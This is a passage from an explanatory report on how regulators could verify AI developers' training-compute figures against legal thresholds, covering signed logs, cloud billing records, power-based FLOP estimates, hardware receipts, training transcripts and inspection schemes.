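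A staged report works as a check because the developer can't change the first version later. Standard cryptographic tools can give every log entry the same protection.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always gives 64 characters in its usual written form. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. In a chained log, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone later edits the January entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the February entry.

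A developer that controls the whole log could still edit the January entries and recalculate every later hash. The chain therefore protects only the entries made before an outsider received a copy of the latest hash. The developer can get a trusted timestamp by sending the hash to an independent service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so anyone can later confirm that the service signed that hash on that date. The service receives only the hash, which reveals nothing about the developer's model. The developer can also sign each entry with its own key, which makes it hard to deny having written the entry.

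A valid signature and timestamp on a log entry prove that the developer claimed a figure at a certain time, but not that the figure is correct. If a developer's software logs 8 × 10^24 FLOP in March for a run that took 1.2 × 10^25, the signature and timestamp will still be valid. If the entries are numbered, a regulator can spot a deleted entry by the gap it leaves, but a job that was never logged leaves no gap.

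Many disputes will be about when a developer first knew that its model would pass the threshold, and a timestamped forecast is good evidence of that. Timestamps also make it harder for a developer to relabel a job as exploratory research once it becomes clear that the compute total is too high. To make a legitimate correction, a developer can add a new entry that refers to the old one instead of overwriting it.

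### What cloud providers can confirm

Many developers rent their chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies keep records for billing and performance monitoring, and they don't rely on the developer's word for the number of chips or hours. Erben and colleagues describe two things a regulator could learn from these records.

A regulator can check the type of work a developer records. A customer that spends long enough using tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network has probably carried out a large training run. Cloud providers could classify work more precisely by applying fixed rules or a trained model to the activity of the cluster or of individual machines.

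A regulator can also check the amount of compute used. The simple method estimates it from the hardware and an assumed utilisation. A more precise method uses data about the cluster's activity, such as the traffic within and between chips. According to Erben and colleagues, both methods give only an upper bound on the size of a training run, because a customer may use the same chips for other work. The simple method gives a true upper bound only if the regulator assumes 100% utilisation.

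An upper bound on compute can show that a developer's run stayed below a threshold, as with Thomson Reuters's final run. In 60 days, 1,000 H100s can perform at most 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP at their 16-bit peak, so no 16-bit run on them in that time could have reached the EU threshold. At their 8-bit peak the limit is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the regulator would also need to know the number format. The bound covers only the chips on that bill.

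The bound is much less informative for large clusters. If a developer rents 16,000 H100s for the same 60 days, the limit at 16-bit precision is 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A declared total of 9 × 10^24 is possible, since it would require only 11% of the chips' capacity. A regulator can't tell from the bill whether the remaining capacity was used for other projects, left idle or used for training that the developer didn't declare.

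These records are also weak evidence when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same corporate group, as with Google's own models. According to the study, a sufficiently motivated developer might evade this kind of oversight even when the two are separate.

The legal obstacles are bigger than the technical ones. Cloud providers already collect much of the data, but according to the study, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its rules abroad or reach agreements with countries such as the United States. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for the records and submits them as proof. This would help an honest developer whose total compute is close to a threshold, but a developer with something to hide wouldn't ask for the records.

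### Runs that nobody declared

A regulator looking for an undeclared run has no record of it to examine, so it has to start from the chips. The study considers requiring cloud providers to identify customers who have access to more than a set amount of compute. Banks have similar "know your customer" duties to prevent money laundering. The information collected could include who ultimately owns the customer and what it wants the compute for. Executive Order 14110 called for a basic version, in which American cloud providers would identify foreign customers training highly capable models and report them to the government.

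Regulators could also keep a map of large clusters and their owners. Some of the information is public. Meta, for example, announced that it was buying 350,000 H100s. Governments could also require chip sellers to disclose large sales, or require owners to report their clusters, as the same order did for clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s. The study also mentions satellite images and energy monitoring, but describes these intrusive methods as a last resort for developers suspected of persistent fraud.

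A map shows only which companies could have trained a model above the threshold, so it is more useful for ruling companies out than for identifying those that did. At 40% utilisation, 350,000 H100s would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours. A company with that many chips could pass the threshold many times a year, so a regulator can learn almost nothing about any particular model from the size of the company's cluster.

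The regulator can also roughly estimate a finished model's pre-training compute from its scores on standard tests, because scaling laws link compute to prediction error, which is related to those scores. A model that scores far above others with the same declared total would be worth investigating. This check needs no confidential information and could reveal a false total as well as a missing one. It gives weak evidence, though, because a distilled model can also score unusually high for its declared total, even when the developer has reported it honestly.

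People inside the company may be the best source, since they know about unrecorded runs and made-up figures. If one of them reports that a job is missing from the ledger, the regulator has something specific to ask for. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the Commission now has a secure inbox where engineers, contractors and compliance staff with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Erben and colleagues would extend this protection to employees of cloud providers.

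### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation that a provider must keep, "or any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance (quoted from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). This wording is broad enough to cover a compute ledger, the inputs to both estimates and the scheduler's records. If a provider gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

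If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of national representatives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission require access for this evaluation to items including source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. This access can be as broad as that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can appoint outside experts after considering any ties they have to the provider, including contracts in at least the previous 12 months.

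These rules are about testing models, and the passages on access don't mention training logs. The rules would still help a regulator check part of a compute claim. An expert with the weights can count the parameters, and one who can run the model can use an operation counter to measure the FLOP per token. Neither measurement would show how many tokens the developer trained on, or how many it generated and discarded. The finished model may also be hosted on a different cluster from the one that trained it.

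Officials have wider powers over AI systems, the products built on models, than over the models themselves. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a summary of the Digital Omnibus, says the AI Office may carry out remote or on-site inspections when supervising AI systems within its remit. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal analysis, also describes inspections of premises for AI systems, but for models it describes only information requests, evaluations and the measures that can follow. Inspectors who could visit a cluster and read its scheduler's database could test a compute record much better than officials who have to ask for a copy.

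Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading AI companies, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). The paper argues that access alone is not enough, because providers also decide what counts as "safe" or as a conclusive test, and don't have to disclose these decisions. This argument is about safety evaluations, but it also applies to compute records. A team inside the company could confirm every logged operation and still not know why the developer had classed a job as exploratory research.

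The AI Office may not have enough staff to examine records this closely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where the dialogues aren't sufficient, according to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

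The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mondaq dates them 29 August, but the press had already reported them by then. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. In October it was reviewing the replies, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026)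 notes that a request does not in itself establish an infringement.

The sources differ on how soon a company risks a fine for not answering a request. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding and lists ignoring one as grounds for a fine. Euractiv reports that the Commission first sends a second request.

None of these accounts mentions compute figures. The closest is Mätzler's remark that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose models and for systemic risk, both of which involve compute. The requests aren't public, so some may have covered compute totals. The emphasis on security is understandable, since the requests followed several serious incidents at large AI companies that summer.

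### Audits in American states

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual outside audits from 2028, and a 2026 California measure provides for a registry of outside auditors. How much either will help a regulator check compute records depends on what the auditors have to examine. An auditor could confirm that a developer followed its published safety policies without opening the compute ledger, and a registry doesn't specify the scope of an audit.

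An auditor testing a compute total could start with the largest entries. For each one, the auditor could compare the chip hours with the cloud provider's bill, repeat a training step with an operation counter switched on, and check that the logged number of steps fits the time the job took. These checks would expose most honest mistakes and make fabrication harder. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly reported testing a developer's compute figure this way.

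## Measuring compute without relying on the developer's software

An auditor who compares a developer's ledger with the scheduler's logs still relies on records that the developer could have altered. Researchers have proposed other ways to measure training compute: estimating it from the power the chips draw, counting operations in tamper-proof hardware, and re-running parts of the training to see whether the results match. Many of these proposals are intended for treaties, since rival governments would have even less reason to trust each other's records than a regulator has to trust a company's. The same methods could support a domestic law.

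### Estimating FLOP from power readings

In 2026, a researcher tested whether someone who can't see a training program's code could still estimate its FLOP from outside signals. The test machine had two V100s, an Nvidia model older than the A100, connected by a fast link called NVLink. The researcher recorded how much power the chips drew, how often their memory was active and how much data crossed the link, then estimated the compute with a formula that amounts to:

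FLOP = (energy used above idle − energy for moving data − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per FLOP

To find the energy values in this formula, the researcher trained small transformers on random tokens and counted the operations with PyTorch's FlopCounterMode. The training jobs covered 88 configurations, with model widths from 512 to 2,048 and sequences of 128 to 4,096 tokens. The researcher fitted the formula to a random two-thirds of the configurations, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 200 times.

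| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Formula with power, memory activity and link traffic | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network with all three signals and the job's duration | 10.4% |

The formula worked better with power alone, so an inspector might need only a power meter. The neural network gave the best result but also used the other two signals, so only the 12.9% figure supports using a power meter by itself.

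An earlier test by the same researcher, on a small single-board computer, the Jetson Orin Nano, had an average error of 4.5% across 21 configurations. The estimates were noticeably worse on the two data-centre chips. When the researcher deliberately tried to mislead the V100 estimator, its median error rose to about 25%, and its worst estimate was 41% too low. With that error, a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be estimated at 9.4 × 10^24, below the EU threshold.

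The method also depends on software running on the machine under test, since the readings came from nvidia-smi and DCGM. An inspector who didn't trust the developer would have to install separate meters. The inspector would also need chips of the same type to run jobs with known FLOP totals. Those totals came from FlopCounterMode, so any error in its formula for attention would carry over into the estimates.

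### From two chips to a large cluster

These results provide little evidence about a cluster of thousands of chips. In the test, each V100 held a complete copy of the model and exchanged data with only one other chip. In a large run, the energy per FLOP also depends on how engineers split the model between chips. The researcher also ran every job at 16-bit precision and kept only configurations in which nvidia-smi showed the chips busy at least 80% of the time. If a developer trained partly with 8-bit numbers, its chips would probably perform more operations per joule, and a formula fitted to 16-bit jobs would underestimate the total.

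The jobs were artificial in other ways too. They all ran for about the same length of time, and each ran alone on the machine, whereas a power meter on a real cluster would also record the developer's other work.

The median error is also taken across a range of configurations, half of which had larger errors. A large run may use a single configuration for months, and the formula's error for that configuration would be systematic, so it wouldn't average out.

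Power readings are more useful for detecting a large run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 possible mechanisms, rates power monitoring as ready for this purpose. Power alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms. Programs that also use signals such as network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when the customer wasn't trying to hide it.

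### Counting operations in secure hardware

A counter attached to the chip could record operations directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG, in which each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, that monitors what the chip sends and receives. The guarantee processor would sign its records with a secret key, which the device would erase if anyone tampered with the enclosure.

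In a large run, each chip calculates part of a training step and passes an intermediate result to other chips. Under this proposal, the chip's guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt showing how many FLOP went into the result. Other processors would add their own chips' work and pass the receipt on. Anyone with the final weights could then trace the receipts back to the random numbers that training began with and add up the FLOP.

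The developer wouldn't have to show all these receipts to a regulator. If three chips contributed 4 × 10^20, 3 × 10^20 and 2 × 10^20 FLOP to a result, the processors could combine their receipts into one for 9 × 10^20 FLOP, or into a statement that the result took less than 10^21 FLOP. With the statement, the regulator would learn which side of a threshold the model was on, but not its architecture or exact total.

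Adding up the chips' receipts can count the same work twice, because chips send results back and forth. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a chip that performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to a second chip, which performs another 1,000 and sends the new result back. If each chip kept only a running total, the second would report 3,000 and the first would add that to its own 2,000, giving a total of 5,000 when the chips had performed only 3,000.

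To prevent this, each device would keep a list with a separate entry for every chip:

1. At the start, each chip restarts with empty memory, and its guarantee processor creates a new identifier with a count of zero.
2. Whenever a chip sends data, its guarantee processor attaches the whole list.
3. The receiving processor compares the incoming list with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip.

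In the example, the first device already has an entry of 2,000 for its own chip. The returning list repeats that entry and adds an entry of 1,000 for the second chip, so the total is 3,000.

Each entry in the list needs 16 bytes for the identifier and 12 for the count. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list covering a million sources would take roughly 30 megabytes, which they consider insignificant compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. The list would add 3% to a one-gigabyte transfer but triple the size of a 15-megabyte one. They suggest that some devices could shorten the list by summarising the counts for a group of chips.

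### Data that comes from outside

Receipts cover only work done on chips that have the device. Weights from an earlier run are just numbers, so if a developer could bring them into a new run labelled as training data, the compute count would restart from zero.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two safeguards. In the first, the device records a hash of all incoming data, and an auditor who has inspected the data, perhaps by checking random samples, later confirms the hash. In the second, the device accepts only data whose hash someone recorded months earlier, for example on a public blockchain. If the devices stopped any run at 10^26 FLOP and new data had to wait three months, a developer would need ten runs in a row to reach 10^27 FLOP, and the waiting alone would take more than two years. The device could still accept small amounts of unexplained data without delay, as long as it logged how much.

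A delay would work poorly for data that developers need quickly, such as conversations with users. Private synthetic data raises a different problem, because the Commission's rule counts the compute used to generate it. If a cluster with the same devices generated the data, the data could come with its own receipt for that compute. Otherwise the regulator would have to rely on the developer's estimate of it.

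### What a signed total would mean

A signed count, like a signed log entry, can still be wrong. Petrie and Aarne assume that each device can keep an up-to-date count for its own chip. They list several ways to do this: read the chip's performance counters, analyse the programs it runs, or estimate the operations from its power use. Errors in any of these methods would carry over into the signed total. A device that relied on power use, for example, would have the same difficulties as the V100 experiment.

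The count also differs from the legal total because it covers all earlier work that could have influenced a result. It would therefore include activation recomputation and evaluations between training steps, which someone would have to subtract using the developer's labels.

In other cases the count would be too low. If a chip generates synthetic data for a day and discards all of it, it sends nothing to the other chips, so its work never appears on their lists. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this possible gap, which matters under the Commission's rule because the rule includes the compute used to generate discarded samples.

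Receipts could also help a regulator look for undeclared runs. The developer would show receipts for everything its chips did and demonstrate that the declared work adds up to the capacity of its data centres, which Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting. Comparing FLOP alone wouldn't work well, because a cluster running at 40% utilisation would appear to have 60% of its capacity missing. The regulator would need an account of the chips' time, including signed records of when they were idle. Even then, the receipts wouldn't cover any chips the developer owned that lacked the device.

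### What someone has to trust

A regulator would no longer have to trust the developer's training software, but would have to trust the guarantee processor's design, its firmware, the factory that made it and the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues would publish the design so that anyone could inspect it. Petrie and Aarne add that for checking past training, it's enough for tampering with many devices to leave visible evidence. If the devices also had to stop a run at a limit, they would need to disable the chip before an attacker could get around the limit.

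*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a related system that uses security features in the AI chips and the ordinary processors that control them. The developer would declare whether each job was training or inference and where in memory the weights would be, and the hardware would certify the job. The scheme works only if neither kind of processor is compromised. A compromised AI chip could exchange data without logging it, and a compromised control processor could send unlogged instructions to an AI chip that was working correctly.

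Ansari argues that the security doesn't have to be perfect, and that the standard should depend on who might cheat. A company trying to avoid reporting duties would realistically attack the firmware or software, and existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle counter such attacks. A state could open and modify individual chips in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive. Ansari considers it a more serious danger that a state could have a flaw inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

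### Re-running parts of the training

A regulator can also check a developer's record by repeating part of the training run. Two runs that start from the same weights and use the same settings and the same data in the same order should end with nearly the same weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes requiring developers to keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data in the order the model processed it, and a series of checkpoints. A verifier would start from one checkpoint, repeat the training steps that followed, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

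The two results won't match exactly, because small differences in how chips carry out the arithmetic build up over many steps. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore use a relative error:

Error = distance between the repeated and recorded results ÷ average distance the weights moved

The error is the distance between the two results, calculated over all the weights at once, divided by the average distance the weights moved in the original and repeated segments. If the weights moved 10 units in both segments and the results are 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen limit.

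Once the verifier accepts a transcript, they can easily calculate the compute from the architecture and number of tokens it records. The token count is the hardest figure to check in an ordinary audit. The transcript must also show where the starting weights came from. Otherwise, a developer could start from a partly trained model and leave its earlier training out of the total. Shavit would require the starting weights to come from a known random number generator, so that a verifier could reproduce them.

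Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier checks a random sample of segments. If 10% of the segments are false, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one false segment. If only 1% are false, the chance is 18%. Sampling is likely to catch widespread false reporting but could miss a small amount, which might still matter for a model just above a threshold.

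The developer must not know in advance which segments the verifier will check. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a procedure in which the developer publishes a single hash covering all the checkpoints from each epoch, or complete pass through the data, once that epoch ends. A random number generated after that determines which segments to check. The developer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest, so it never has to store more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the selected segments. Large language models are often trained on most of their data only once, so their developers would have to apply the procedure at shorter intervals to save much storage.

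### Cheaper tests for every segment

Choi and colleagues developed a test that doesn't repeat any training. A model temporarily does better on texts it has just learned from than on similar texts it has never seen. They measure this effect, which they call memorisation, as:

Memorisation = average prediction error on unseen texts − prediction error on the training text

If a transcript is accurate, memorisation of a segment's data should jump at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then fade. If the developer made up the checkpoint or skipped much of the data, the jump should be smaller or missing. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models, memorisation peaked where expected, and the pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. The verifier needs only a small sample of each segment's data, so it can test every segment this way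 and re-run the training, which takes more compute, only for suspicious ones.

A missing jump shows that a developer claimed to have used more data than it did. A developer near a compute threshold is more likely to want to hide training than to overstate it. Re-running the training is a more direct check for hidden training, because the declared data alone wouldn't move the weights to the recorded checkpoint.

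These tests can't guarantee that a transcript is true. Researchers first proposed re-running in 2021 as a way to prove who owned a model, and others later found ways to forge the evidence. Forgery is a greater risk in regulation because a developer has the true transcript and may be willing to spend more compute on a false one, while someone who steals a model usually doesn't have the original transcript or the money to repeat the training. Choi and colleagues report that their tests catch all the attacks known from the earlier research, and ask others to look for new ones. Their defence relies partly on developers fixing the order of the data and the random numbers before training begins.

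That is difficult in reinforcement learning, because the training data doesn't exist until the model generates it. Shavit saw no obvious solution in 2023, and developers have since relied on reinforcement learning much more. A transcript of the training steps also wouldn't show how many attempts or synthetic samples a developer generated and threw away.

### Finding runs that have no transcript

A transcript, like the developer's logs, doesn't cover undeclared runs, so Shavit adds a second record that the chips' firmware would create. At random moments, the firmware would pause a chip's work, save the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory, and store a hash of them. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the transcript of the run that produced each one. The developer would have no valid transcript for weights from an undeclared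 run.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. The calculation assumes that each chip is about as fast as an H100 and saves its weights once every ten days on average.

| Size of run | Owner with 1,000 chips | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 132 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
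| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | Too few chips to finish in a year | 60 | 6,020 |

For a run close to the EU threshold, inspectors would examine fewer than 1% of an owner's chips each year. The figures apply only if the developer continues the run to at least twice the listed size, because weights saved before the run passes the limit don't show a violation. To catch a run that stops at 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to plan for half that size, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

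Shavit also estimated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections a year per inspector. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Epoch AI more recently put the number of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, which would roughly double the estimate if nothing else changed.

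The snapshot firmware can't easily distinguish training a model from simulating the climate, so Shavit would exempt some chips until researchers find a reliable test. Until then, the guarantee would cover only the chips the developer had agreed to have monitored.

### The cost of re-running, and what it reveals

Choi and colleagues estimate that their checks could add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, that is about 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or two weeks for 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Developers would also have to store many checkpoints that they now delete, which could be expensive. A checkpoint with everything needed to resume training might take 14 bytes per parameter, or 5.7 terabytes for a model of that size, so 1,000 checkpoints would take 5.7 petabytes.

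Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than cost, because a transcript contains almost everything a competitor would want to know. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier is allowed to see the data and weights and will keep them safe. Shavit instead proposes a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would first give the verifier only hashes of the transcript. Later it would load the files into the trusted cluster, which would check that they matched the hashes, repeat the selected segments and report only whether the transcript had passed.

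*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also says that re-running in a mutually trusted data centre could verify practically every property of a training run. But someone would have to build that data centre with enough suitable chips to hold the largest models, and Shavit acknowledges that maintaining such a cluster could be hard.

### How ready the methods are

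Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table shows the ratings most relevant to measuring compute.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection | Electricity meters at data centres, and FLOP estimates on small machines |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Established practice in nuclear verification |
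| Operation counters on the chip | Requires research and development | H100 performance counters, designed for debugging |
| Signed flexHEG receipts | Requires research and development | Published designs |
| Training transcripts | Requires research and development | Tests on small language models |

The mechanisms that could provide a reliable FLOP total are therefore the least mature. The H100's counters already track FLOP and would be the cheapest starting point, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner because firmware can access them. Ansari defines "requires research and development" as plausible but without a working prototype. This slightly understates the progress on transcripts, since Choi and colleagues have tested their methods on real models, but nobody has shown that they work on a frontier run with reinforcement learning.

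In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight detailed proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include checks on the chips themselves, and three include re-running declared work. They think a combination of these measures would be enough to control the facilities that inspectors know about, partly because any facility whose work inspectors can't verify could be switched off as a last resort. Their conclusion doesn't show that the measurements are accurate enough to settle a dispute about a threshold.

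### Cost, control and chips already in use

New hardware would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to their leading designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier training. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but even if manufacturers had started when the proposal appeared in April 2025, the shortest estimate would run to about the end of 2028.

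Their faster option is to replace a part in existing servers, most likely the network card that connects each chip to the rest of the cluster. They think this could take two to four years if the work is straightforward. However, an owner could disconnect a removable part more easily, so it would still need a secure enclosure. They estimate that a major development project would cost $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for its separate parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years. They suggest that developers might accept a 1–2% increase in costs for the finished device, or 5% if a regulation required it. These figures are targets, since nobody has built the device at scale.

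Chip owners may also object that a device able to count operations could be used to stop their chips. Ansari notes that such control would give the few countries that produce advanced chips power over everyone else. Petrie and Aarne reply that the devices could require approval from several named parties before accepting new rules. A regulator that only wants to measure compute could also leave out the ability to stop a chip.

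Firmware is a quicker option for chips already in use. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), governments could introduce a licensing system within a year. Chips would need regular permission to keep working, and each licence would allow a fixed number of FLOP. But a licence limits how much a chip computes without recording which model the computation was for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips could start logging model weights in one to five years. It considers this worth trying even on existing chips, although their weaker security would make the logs easier to falsify.

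All these methods require inspectors to know where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centres for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so a government could find more. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a hidden data centre of that size could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month.
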